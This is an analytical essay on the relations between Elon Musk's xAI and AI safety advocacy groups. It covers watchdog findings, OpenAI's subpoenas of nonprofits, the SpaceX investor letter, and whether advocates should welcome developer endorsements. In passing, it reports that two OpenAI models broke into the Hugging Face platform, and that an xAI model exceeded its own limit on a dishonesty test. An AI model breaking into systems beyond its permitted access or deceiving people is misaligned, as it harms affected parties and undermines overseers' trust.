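Hendrycks's influence is easiest to see in xAI's choice of tests. The Center for AI Safety helped create WMDP and the practical virology test, both of which xAI used in its draft framework of February 2025. The Center and Scale AI also developed MASK, the dishonesty test on which xAI based its limit for loss of control that August. Other developers use some of these tests too, so xAI might have chosen them without his advice. But MASK was less than six months old at the time, and a connection through Hendrycks is the most likely reason xAI featured it so prominently.

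xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 despite the model's score on MASK, a test designed by its own safety adviser's organisation. The adviser, Hendrycks, may have objected in private, but he had no authority to stop a release. If Devin Kim's allegation about a co-founder is true, even Musk's instructions on safety were not always carried out.

His advice may also have contributed to things that went better, such as the on-time release of the draft framework or Grok 4.5's filters on biology requests. No public document shows what he recommended or what xAI rejected. This is a general weakness of working from inside, since outsiders can't tell an adviser who succeeds quietly from one the company ignores.

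### The dispute over Gray Swan

Hendrycks faced a complaint in 2024 that was unrelated to xAI. He had invested in Gray Swan AI, which makes tools for assessing the risks of AI models. Critics of SB 1047 said he stood to gain because the bill would create demand for such tools. Hendrycks replied on X that he would sell his stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

This was the stronger of the two charges, because Hendrycks owned part of a company that could have gained customers from SB 1047's yearly audits, while he had no stake in xAI. Selling his stake in the company would remove the financial conflict, but the sale came only after people had complained. By then, the bill's opponents had been able to present one of its main advocates as someone who stood to profit from it.

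### Devin Kim's appointment

On 2 June 2026 the Center for AI Safety named Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, as its president. A week later he sued xAI, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns.

The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), presents Kim's time at xAI purely as a qualification and mentions neither the dismissal nor the coming lawsuit. Kim had joined xAI early and led work on research infrastructure and on tools for post-training, the stage at which developers shape how a trained model behaves. He had previously worked on trust and safety systems at Scale AI. At the Center he would run the research programme and organisational strategy in a newly created post. Hendrycks praised his experience of building advanced AI systems.

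Hendrycks remained executive director. The announcement does not mention his role at xAI, and it is unclear whether he still has it. If he does, one of the Center's two most senior people advises xAI while the other is suing it.

Kim knows a great deal about how Grok was built. That should help an organisation that studies AI risk, but confidentiality agreements and the lawsuit probably restrict what he can share. The appointment makes it harder for the Center to criticise xAI, because the company can now reply that the Center's president has a claim against it in court.

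The Center also has a practical reason to maintain working relations with developers. On the day it announced Kim's appointment, it set up the Frontier Security Institute in Washington to connect AI developers with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. xAI is one of the Pentagon's suppliers.

### The watchdogs

The Midas Project, a small non-profit founded by Tyler Johnston, collects the safety promises that AI developers make, checks whether they keep them, and looks for unannounced changes to their policies. One of its projects tracks the commitments that xAI and other companies signed in Seoul in 2024.

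This method suits a company like xAI, which had set itself a deadline of 10 May 2025 for its final safety framework. xAI missed the deadline, The Midas Project pointed this out within days, and the technology press reported it. The group could make its case by checking the deadline in xAI's own draft, without access to Grok or a technical argument about risk.

The criticism may have sped up the final framework, which xAI published in August. But in July the company had also agreed to sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which gave it another reason to finish that summer.

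AI Lab Watch had more success comparing xAI's documents with each other, which is how it found the Grok Code Fast 1 breach. The press reported the finding, but xAI did not withdraw the model. xAI dropped its numerical limits in June 2026 while rewriting its whole framework to match the EU's code, so the embarrassment of 2025 may have had little to do with that change. Still, being caught gave xAI a reason to avoid publishing numbers that a watchdog could check.

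In August 2025 a coalition of consumer groups led by Public Citizen asked the White House budget office to bar federal agencies from using Grok, citing its antisemitic posts and unreliability. The following month the government's purchasing agency agreed to a deal that let agencies use Grok for 42 cents each.

### The letter to SpaceX's investors

On 19 May 2026, a day before SpaceX publicly filed the prospectus for its planned share sale, four non-profits published an open letter warning investors about "unpriced risks" at xAI. WIRED reports that one of them, Guidelight AI Standards, helped write it. Steven Adler, who had criticised the Grok 4 release, founded Guidelight with Page Hedley, a former policy adviser at OpenAI. Private donors fund the group, and the letter was its first public action. The other signatories were The Midas Project, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology,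 and Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 under its earlier name, Encode Justice.

The signatories wanted SpaceX to say whether xAI would keep developing frontier models. SpaceX had just agreed to sell much of its computing capacity to Anthropic, and investors could not tell whether xAI was still competing or had become mainly a supplier. If xAI was going to continue, the signatories wanted it to publish a plan for safety and governance. They also asked for enough further disclosure for investors to judge the risks themselves.

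They noted that xAI lacked the kind of detailed plans its competitors had published for preventing cyberattacks with their models. They also cited Grok's remarks about "white genocide", its sexualised images, which had prompted at least 37 attorneys general to write to the company, and press reports that xAI had few people working on safety. Adler suggested that investors ask how much it would cost xAI to manage its risks properly, and what would happen if it didn't.

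Most of this concerned harms far smaller than a catastrophe. That focus made sense for an audience of investors, who can estimate the cost of lawsuits over images more easily than the cost of a small chance of mass casualties. The signatories were also fair to xAI. They credited it with widening an agreement that lets the government test its models before release, and wrote that its record "has not, by itself, foreclosed a better future for the company".

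Hedley was harsher in an interview with WIRED, saying that xAI's safety practices were the worst "nearly across the board" among frontier developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The published ratings mostly also place xAI below those three. He also said that xAI had far more safety incidents than would be expected from its market share. That claim is harder to interpret because Grok posts many of its replies publicly on X, where people notice its mistakes, while most chatbot conversations are private.

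The prospectus met these demands only in part, and it could hardly have been a reply, since SpaceX filed it the next day. In it, SpaceX warned that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have fewer safety filters, could damage the company's reputation and attract regulators' attention, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. SpaceX had also set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, some of which might come from complaints about Grok's images. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, called the disclosures about Grok "unvarnished".

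Investors learned from those warnings that Grok might get SpaceX sued, but there is no sign that SpaceX gave them a safety and governance plan explaining what it intended to do about that risk. SpaceX released its new safety framework only after its shares had begun trading, and SB 53 required one in any case. The release of Grok 4.5 in July confirmed that xAI was still building advanced models.

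SOC Investment Group, which represents shareholders, also found gaps in SpaceX's IPO filing. On 16 June it complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the filing did not mention how many of xAI's co-founders had left after the merger, as Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports. The departures matter for safety as well as for the share price, because a safety framework is of little use without people who have the authority to apply it.

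The letter had no visible effect on the sale. Reports before the letter had put SpaceX's target at up to $75 billion, and the company raised $75 billion. Shareholders who now want changes at xAI have little power to force them. SpaceX said in its amended prospectus that Musk's class of shares would let him elect a majority of the board, and that he would also choose the remaining directors as long as he held most of the combined votes.

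The letter may still matter in court. It had warned that xAI faced a greater risk of litigation than its rivals, and three states sued over Grok's images in November and December. If shareholders ever claim that SpaceX misled them about xAI, they can cite the letter as a public warning from before the listing, while SpaceX can cite it, along with its own risk warnings, as proof that investors knew about the risks.

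### How soon after the endorsement

Few safety groups publicly praised Musk's endorsement of SB 1047, and the first formal criticism of xAI came within four months. In December 2024, the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for the bill and had once received money from Musk, gave xAI a D-minus in its first AI Safety Index. Only Meta did worse, with an F.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who had argued that Musk's post was sincere, took longer to lose patience. In July 2025 he attacked Grok 4's safety at length in "Worse Than MechaHitler". He had always had doubts about xAI, and his belief that Musk was sincere did not depend on the company behaving well.

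Encode's first major action against xAI seems to have been the investor letter, almost 21 months after the endorsement. Long before that, in December 2024, it had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company, though Encode had its own reasons to oppose the conversion.

The Center for AI Safety does not appear to have campaigned against xAI. This may not be special treatment, since the Center concentrates on research and seldom criticizes individual companies. But its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the Center is following its usual practice or being loyal to the company. The Center could reduce the doubt by saying whether Hendrycks is still an adviser and whether he takes part in the Center's decisions about xAI.

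### Comparison with other developers

Advocates' reactions to other companies that did the same things are the best test of whether they treated Musk differently. Three developers released important models in 2025 without a system card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said the model needed no card because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card six weeks later.

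Google's delay was the shorter of the two, but it drew the most organised response. PauseAI, a protest group that wants to halt development of the most powerful models, demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office in June. In August it published a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Researchers at rival companies were the loudest critics of Grok 4, and they posted on social media. Adler criticised OpenAI and xAI on much the same grounds.

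Watchdogs have also accused OpenAI, an xAI competitor, of breaking its own framework. In February 2026, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards its framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards did not apply to this model. The case against xAI over Grok Code Fast 1 was simpler, since it required only comparing two numbers, but SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI released that model, so OpenAI faced the more serious accusation of breaking the law.

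Safety advocates have also criticized Anthropic, despite its reputation for caution. In March 2025 The Midas Project noticed that the company had removed from its website the safety promises it had made to the Biden administration. That June, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch argued that test reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly failed to support the companies' claims that their models were safe. In September, two activists held hunger strikes at Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London to protest the race to build advanced AI.

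In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's second index found that every major developer, including xAI, lacked robust plans for assessing risks and controlling its systems, though it credited OpenAI and Anthropic with becoming more open (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI has faced by far the most sustained campaign, and several of the people behind the xAI letter took part. In April 2025 Hedley organised an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company's restructuring. Two months later The Midas Project and another watchdog published *The OpenAI Files*, a long collection of complaints about OpenAI's leadership and governance. The two former OpenAI employees who criticised xAI had spent much longer criticising OpenAI, which makes it harder to argue that they attacked xAI to help their old company.

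xAI made a change to its own legal form with much less fuss. It had started as a benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider the public good as well as profit, and it gave up that status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The change became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it, and no comparable campaign followed. The two cases are not equal. OpenAI had been a charity, so the attorneys general had real power over its plans, and a campaign could hope to win concessions. xAI had always been a business, and nobody outside it had to approve the change.

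Those differences explain most of the gap in attention. OpenAI also had many more users and, for most of this period, better models. xAI escaped some scrutiny because it published little, so critics had less to analyse. There is no good evidence that advocates, except possibly the Center for AI Safety, held back criticism because Musk had supported their bill. They did not single him out either. When they judged xAI more harshly than its competitors, as Hedley did, they could usually cite something it had done or failed to publish.

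### Responses to Musk's statements in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down, and Musk shared it about an hour later with the words "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, called this a shock because Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier calls. Berkowitz overlooks the 2023 pause letter, which Musk signed before announcing xAI.

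Two days later Musk said on a podcast that the danger of AI was "very significant at this point", and that people should believe employees of Anthropic and OpenAI when they call their own models dangerous. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, quotes the remark but mainly criticizes Amodei, whose proposals he considered "relatively toothless". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic, but not xAI, to slow down without waiting for the government.

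Safety groups also concentrated on Amodei, and none seems to have made a prominent statement about Musk's support. Amodei's 3,800 words of argument and proposals gave them more to examine than Musk's three words. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts how advanced AI might develop, was still debating Amodei's ideas in December. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the group commended him for publishing a second essay, then set out serious disagreements with it. The group argued that making superintelligent AI safe would probably take many years of slower development, and therefore a deal with China, while Amodei seemed to think that an American slowdown might be enough.

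*Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (Huamani, 2026) quotes an interview with The Economist that summer in which he had been more specific. He proposed that the heads of the leading AI companies meet to discuss safety, and that each company give its competitors a week or two to examine a new model before release. He argued that rivals would understand the technology better than government officials and would "have an incentive to keep the others honest".

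OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results. Having rivals test each other's models has merit, since the rival employees who criticised Grok 4 were expert and motivated. But competitors also have reasons to exaggerate each other's faults or to agree not to look too hard, and Musk did not say who would decide whether a model could be released. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have gone to court over a dangerous model.

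In his essay, Amodei asked developers to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, with offices, badges and company laptops. This request is a more immediate test of Musk's support. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to it. Huamani reports no such promise from Musk, and no safety group appears to have publicly pressed him for one.

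## What has the link with Musk cost safety groups?

Legal trouble is the best-documented harm. In 2025 OpenAI, which Musk was suing, subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, partly to find out whether he was backing them. Encode and The Midas Project denied taking money from him. Musk's work for the Trump administration that year also put the government's AI safety staff at risk. It is much less clear whether the link with him has reduced political support for advocates.

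### Encode's court brief

In his second lawsuit, Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, and late in 2024 he asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply until the trial. Encode, one of SB 1047's three sponsors, then asked to file an amicus brief, which lets someone outside a case give the court their view. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) backed only the part of Musk's request that would have stopped OpenAI from restructuring as a for-profit company. Encode took no position on his request to stop OpenAI from discouraging its investors from funding rivals such as xAI.

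The argument in Encode's brief did not depend on Musk. Encode argued that OpenAI's non-profit board had a legal duty to put its mission first, while directors of the planned company would have to balance the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. Those directors would owe the public no duty under Delaware law. Encode also expected OpenAI to lose two safeguards: its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building human-level AI and help it instead, and the board's power to cancel investors' equity if safety required it. Geoffrey Hinton and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell supported the brief in a press release from Encode (2024).

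Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted Encode's brief, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, but refused the injunction in March 2025. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she called it "a toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, and pointed to evidence that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. But she thought the public interest was important enough to justify an early trial on the charitable trust claim. Encode's brief was mostly about the public interest, so it may have helped persuade her.

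### What OpenAI asked for

One evening in August 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena from OpenAI for documents. Encode, which had three full-time employees and was campaigning for the legislature to pass SB 53, received one too. Calvin did not describe the episode in full until Newsom had signed the bill. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that he had not wanted a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill.

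OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then published the list of nine requests, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #15*. Five concerned dealings with Musk, and two of those also covered Meta, Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. A sixth concerned attempts to buy OpenAI, including the bid Musk had led that February. The other three were not limited to Musk. OpenAI wanted to know who had funded Encode, how much they had given and when, and it wanted all of Encode's documents about OpenAI's governance and all those about SB 53.

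The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that The Midas Project and its founder, Tyler Johnston, each received a 15-page subpoena, and that there were at least seven recipients in all. Johnston said complying would in practice have meant handing over a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring. That could have been more damaging than any answer about money, because the watchdog relies on people inside AI companies.

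### Did the groups have ties to Musk?

Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. Encode had already said in its brief that nobody except Encode and its lawyers had paid for the filing. Encode objected to the subpoena and handed over no documents. Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have replied "man I wish".

Musk and Encode may be indirectly connected. An article republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reports that Encode received money from the Future of Life Institute, where Musk is an adviser. Musk was an early donor to the institute, but its largest known gift came from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin in 2021. A grant from the institute is therefore poor evidence that Musk was paying for Encode's work, although it could explain why OpenAI asked about the institute by name.

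OpenAI had even less evidence for suspecting a link between Musk and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, another critic of the restructuring. It suspected one because the coalition's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that the owners had named the company after the street's old name. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gets conspiracy brained, sues nonprofits* adds that OpenAI had called the man living in the house a "prop" used to hide an opponent's identity.

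Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, compared Encode with three other recipients: The Midas Project, the campaign group Eko, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). None of those three had filed a brief in Musk's case. Page wrote that all four groups had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring and had also criticised Musk. He was not neutral, because he had worked with several of the groups, but anyone can check his claims against court filings and the groups' public campaigns. His list does not include the Center for AI Safety, whose director did advise xAI.

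Encode's brief in Musk's lawsuit linked it to him in a limited way and gave OpenAI a reason to ask questions. The Midas Project had stayed out of the lawsuit and got a subpoena anyway, so keeping away from Musk would probably not have protected a group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring.

### OpenAI's defence

Kwon defended the subpoenas by saying that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI through the courts and that Encode was one of the first outsiders to support him. He found it odd that a safety group would "side with Elon", and said Encode's funding was not fully public. OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were working with its critics. He called subpoenas a routine part of litigation and said the word "all" was standard, because lawyers ask for everything and then negotiate. OpenAI's outside law firm said the person serving the papers had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

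OpenAI had some right to investigate. It had countersued Musk for harassment, and Page accepted that the company could seek relevant information from third parties if its requests were narrow and had a factual basis. Mowshowitz harshly criticized the subpoenas as a whole but did not object to the request about donations from Musk.

The rest is harder to defend. OpenAI did not need all of a small nonprofit's correspondence about SB 53 to find out whether Musk was involved, and several of the legislators and former employees in that correspondence had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI's offer to negotiate also seems to have led to little negotiation with Encode. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to Encode's objection, though Kwon described civil exchanges between the two sides' lawyers. Calvin also said that a magistrate judge had criticised how OpenAI had gathered evidence for the case.

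It is unclear whether OpenAI meant to frighten its critics. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for 20 years, had never heard of a company behaving like this, but he thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI employee, thought Lee's phrase "scorched-earth" was extremely hyperbolic. Lee's explanation is less convincing because Kwon defended the requests when he could have blamed the lawyers.

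The subpoenas caused the groups legal work and worry. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life, and The Verge reports that insurers turned down The Midas Project. But there is no sign that the subpoenas weakened SB 53, which became law a few weeks later. They also embarrassed OpenAI, whose head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and warned that the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

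### How the lawsuit ended

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, leaving the non-profit in formal control. On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. It had deliberated for about two hours, according to DW. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports her saying there was so much evidence for the verdict that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

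The jury never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk emphasized this and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The case failed because Musk sued too late, which had nothing to do with whether the restructuring was good for the public. For Encode, this was a practical drawback of supporting someone else's lawsuit. Encode had also campaigned for the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, which they could do regardless of when Musk sued.

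The accusation of hidden ties has continued since the trial. OpenAI's web page "The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI", which was still online in November 2026, describes a "smear campaign headed by Elon and his intermediaries". The page does not name Encode or The Midas Project as intermediaries, but it does not withdraw the earlier suspicions about them either.

### Musk's role in the Trump administration

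From January to May 2025, Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office Trump created to cut federal spending and staff. Richard Blumenthal, the senior Democrat on the Senate's investigations subcommittee, wrote to six of Musk's companies on 5 February. He was concerned that Musk's government role could give xAI an advantage over its competitors and influence over the agencies that oversee it.

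xAI answered in a short letter, which the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025) published with Blumenthal's reply. It wrote that developing such powerful technology was "an awesome responsibility that we take seriously", but that laws for people serving in the executive branch were "outside our ken". It did not say how it was handling Musk's conflicts of interest. Blumenthal called the answer "blatantly, brazenly unresponsive" and asked xAI again to confirm that it would preserve its records.

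His second letter, dated 25 February, raised a more direct conflict with Musk's warnings about AI. Blumenthal cited press reports that DOGE planned to dismiss as many as 500 people at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, including most of the staff of the US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models for the kinds of danger Musk had described.

The layoffs that winter fell mainly on recent hires, who were easier to dismiss, and the institute was so new that most of its staff were recent hires. The reported plan therefore doesn't show that Musk singled out the institute, which survived and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation by the government in June 2025. Still, Musk was unusually well placed to ask for an exception, and he does not appear to have done so publicly.

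This harmed AI safety, but not because advocates were associated with Musk. DOGE would have had the same power over the institute even if every safety group had rejected his support for SB 1047. His earlier support also did not keep advocates quiet. Fortune reported that they attacked the plan as soon as it became public.

### Did his name change political support?

The evidence is anecdotal and mixed. Musk became deeply unpopular with Democrats in 2025, which could have harmed any cause linked to him. But Newsom signed SB 53 four months after Musk left the government, even though its author had publicly welcomed Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 a year earlier. Blumenthal was angry at Musk but still joined the Republican senator Josh Hawley in September 2025 to introduce a bill that would make developers of the most advanced AI submit their models for federal testing.

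The actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Newsom to sign SB 1047 in September 2024, after Musk had endorsed both the bill and Trump, so Musk's support did not drive away every ally on the left. But SAG-AFTRA is only one union, and it acted before DOGE existed, so we can't tell from this how unions felt about Musk a year later.

The evidence that Musk helped win Republican support is no better, since no Republican is known to have voted for SB 1047 because of him. His value as an ally also changed quickly. He fell out with Trump in public within a week of leaving the government, but they were talking again by the time Trump shelved an order on model testing in May 2026. If the disputed press reports about that order are right, Musk used his access to Trump against a safety measure.

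Pollsters could test whether Musk's support affects public opinion of SB 1047 by describing the bill to two random groups of voters and mentioning his support to only one. No known poll on SB 1047 has done this. General ratings of Musk can't show this effect, because someone may dislike him and still support rules he supports.

Kwon evidently thought the link with Musk looked bad, since he used it to question Encode's motives. This may have persuaded some people, but it annoyed others who weren't fond of Musk. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, wrote that he disagreed with much of what Musk did but found it "dishonest" to use him to cast doubt on all of OpenAI's critics.

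### What the groups got in return

Encode got an early chance to put its case to a federal judge, in a lawsuit Musk was paying for. That was valuable for an organisation with three employees, because outsiders usually have no right to sue over how a charity is run. Beyond this and the publicity from Musk's 2024 endorsement, the benefits are hard to find. There is no public sign that he helped the groups with their legal costs or used his White House position to protect them.

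The safety groups did not protect Musk either. On 19 May 2026, the day after the jury ruled against him, four nonprofits published their warning to SpaceX's investors about xAI. Three of them, Encode, The Midas Project and LASST, had received subpoenas from OpenAI the year before.

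## Should advocates welcome support from a developer like this?

Advocates should accept support for a good bill from such a developer and keep criticising its conduct. An endorsement can help a bill whatever the motive behind it, and accepting one does advocates little harm unless they stay silent about the developer in return. Before entering a partnership, in which it lends the developer its advice or name for years, a safety group needs much better evidence that the developer would accept binding rules.

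### Four policies

A group that receives support of this kind has four broad choices:

- silent welcome: accept the support and stay quiet about the developer's conduct
- critical welcome: accept the support and criticise the conduct
- conditional partnership: work with the developer only while it meets stated conditions
- refusal: turn the support down

Safety groups have published very little about how they would decide whether to welcome such support, so the arguments below are reconstructions unless they are attributed by name.

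Nathan Calvin of Encode both welcomed and criticized OpenAI's position in August 2026, just after the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), Calvin wrote that policymakers were still new to the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release, so it helped to have OpenAI say so. He also called the company's statement about supporting SB 53 "a little funny", given how it had behaved at the time.

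Zvi Mowshowitz treated Musk similarly. He praised the 2024 endorsement, and a year later he responded to Grok 4's overdue model card in *AI #131 Part 2* with "Better late than never", under the heading "Safety Third at xAI".

The other three policies are harder to find in practice. The Center for AI Safety's behaviour towards xAI looks like silent welcome from outside, but the Center rarely criticises any company. The letter to SpaceX's investors set out what xAI should disclose, but its signatories did not offer to work with the company in return. No safety group seems to have refused Musk's endorsement.

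### The case for welcoming support

A legislator's vote counts the same regardless of who persuaded them or why, so advocates have good reason to accept an endorsement that might change votes. Musk's post probably changed none, but advocates could not have known that two days before the Assembly voted, and thanking him had almost no downside.

As a binding law, SB 1047 would also have constrained xAI, whether or not Musk meant what he wrote. With a voluntary promise, the public has to rely on the developer's good faith.

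An insincere developer could endorse a bill it expects to fail and get credit without having to comply with anything. But it would be taking a risk, because it would have to obey the law if the bill passed, and advocates lose nothing by letting it try.

Advocates should worry more about a supporter that uses its position to weaken a bill. Musk asked for no changes to SB 1047. Anthropic asked for several, which displeased some of the bill's supporters, including William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely. Advocates have to judge each of such a company's amendments on its merits, which they can do without deciding how sincere the company is.

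Public support also leaves a record that others can quote. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the Senate it was "vital" for AI companies to meet safety requirements, including pre-release testing and publication of the results. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan later quoted this testimony in a letter to him. The day after OpenAI came out against SB 1047, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, reminded Newsom and the legislature's leaders that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation. "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it," they wrote, adding that OpenAI had already promised to do most of what the bill required.

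The reminder did not change OpenAI's position on the bill. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) helps explain why. It is about how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but the reasoning also applies here. A public commitment restrains whoever makes it only if some audience would punish them for breaking it and the punishment would outweigh what they stood to gain. OpenAI suffered some embarrassment in 2024 but evidently preferred that to the bill.

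Musk left a similar record. Business Insider quotes another post in which he said he was "just being consistent with what I've been saying for 20 years". When xAI took no public position on SB 53 a year later, anyone could have quoted those words and asked why. Safety groups seem to have done little of this. Such a record does help advocates, but only if they use it, which a group that has chosen to welcome support silently can't do.

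The last argument is that rejecting converts discourages others. A company that expects only abuse for changing its mind has less reason to change it. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, September 2026) announced OpenAI's support for several bills and admitted that the company had not endorsed some of them in the past. People are more willing to make such an admission if they don't expect their critics to use it against them.

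There is little evidence, though, that advocates' treatment of OpenAI had much to do with its change. Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs team, attributed the change to a jump in what AI models could do, and two of OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that July.

Welcoming all supporters equally warmly can also reward those who wait. In May 2026 Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, which adds outside audits to the kind of disclosure that California and New York already require. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that Build American AI, an industry campaign group, declared its support only after the bill had passed. One OpenAI researcher called this "a possible sign of improvement". It may have been, but it came too late to help the bill pass the legislature. Advocates can be polite about such support and still save most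 of their thanks for people who back a bill before its outcome is known.

### The case against

Critics would call Musk's endorsement safetywashing, or using talk of safety to gain a reputation that one's conduct has not earned. *Safetywashing*, the online essay that proposed the term, adapts it from "greenwashing". According to the essay, the oil company Chevron spends little on its two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California and many millions on advertisements about it. Musk's post could have a similar effect if people who remember it assume that xAI must be a careful company.

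But the essay also says that greenwashing often does some good. Hotels that ask guests to reuse their towels may mainly want to save money, but they probably save some water too. An endorsement can also help a bill while giving a false impression of the endorser. Advocates need to correct that impression, and they can do so without rejecting the help. Safetywashing is therefore a strong objection to welcoming support silently, but only a weak one if advocates also criticize the developer.

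Far more people hear about a post by Musk than about a critique of a model card, so a group that welcomes his support would do better to include its criticism of xAI in the same statement than to publish it months later.

Advocates who welcome such support may also lose credibility, since people listen to them partly because they seem independent of any company. But refusing Musk's endorsement would have done little to protect them, because OpenAI subpoenaed even groups that had stayed out of his lawsuit. Disclosing their funders or criticising xAI by name would help them more.

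A group that works with OpenAI would face a different suspicion. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who heads a company that makes AI control systems. He argued that the stricter rules OpenAI wanted could become a "moat" against newer competitors, who would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring. He also thought the protections might be necessary.

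He is right, and the same is true of Musk's motives in 2024. Advocates can answer the charge by showing who would have to pay to comply. SB 53's main duties apply only to large developers, so they would affect a small start-up only if lawmakers later extended them.

Developers that behave better also have reason to object if advocates welcome Musk's support. *Beware safety-washing* compares safety-washing to misleading animal welfare labels on food, which undermine the few farmers who have worked to treat their animals better. Anthropic negotiated over the text of SB 1047, faced a call for a boycott because of its position, and endorsed SB 53 the following year. If Musk earned the same standing with a single post, developers would have little reason to do more.

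A commenter on *Beware safety-washing* draws a parallel with Fair Trade, where the arrival of major companies seems to have weakened existing standards and produced many undemanding certificates. The commenter treats this as weak evidence for limiting AI developers' say in safety decisions, and it is weak, since coffee and AI models have little in common. Still, the parallel is a stronger objection to partnership than to accepting an endorsement. A joint project or an adviser's title looks much more like a certificate than a group's statement that Musk is right about one bill, which nobody will mistake for one.

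The hardest objection to answer is that people are reluctant to criticise an ally. Dan Hendrycks's role at xAI raises the same concern.

A group that welcomes support but stays critical still faces this temptation, because it has to decide each time whether a failing is worth a quarrel. The best argument for refusing support is that it removes the temptation. Written conditions are a less drastic remedy. A group that has announced in advance what would end a partnership does not have to find the courage later, and it will look bad if it ignores its own rule.

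### How much does an endorsement reveal?

An endorsement is evidence of sincerity only if insincere developers are less likely than sincere ones to give it. A worked example with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

Imagine 1,000 developers, half of whom are sincere, meaning that they would accept binding rules. Suppose 60 percent of the sincere developers and 30 percent of the insincere ones would post their support for a bill like SB 1047. Then 300 sincere and 150 insincere developers would post. Two-thirds of those who post are sincere, so a post should raise an advocate's estimate of the chance that a developer is sincere from 50 to 67 percent.

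Now suppose that advocates look for a more demanding step instead, such as holding back a finished model until outside testers have examined it. Sixty percent of sincere developers would still take it, but only 6 percent of insincere ones would. That gives 300 sincere developers and 30 insincere ones, so a developer who takes the step has a 91 percent chance of being sincere. The added demand helps only because it deters insincere developers more than sincere ones.

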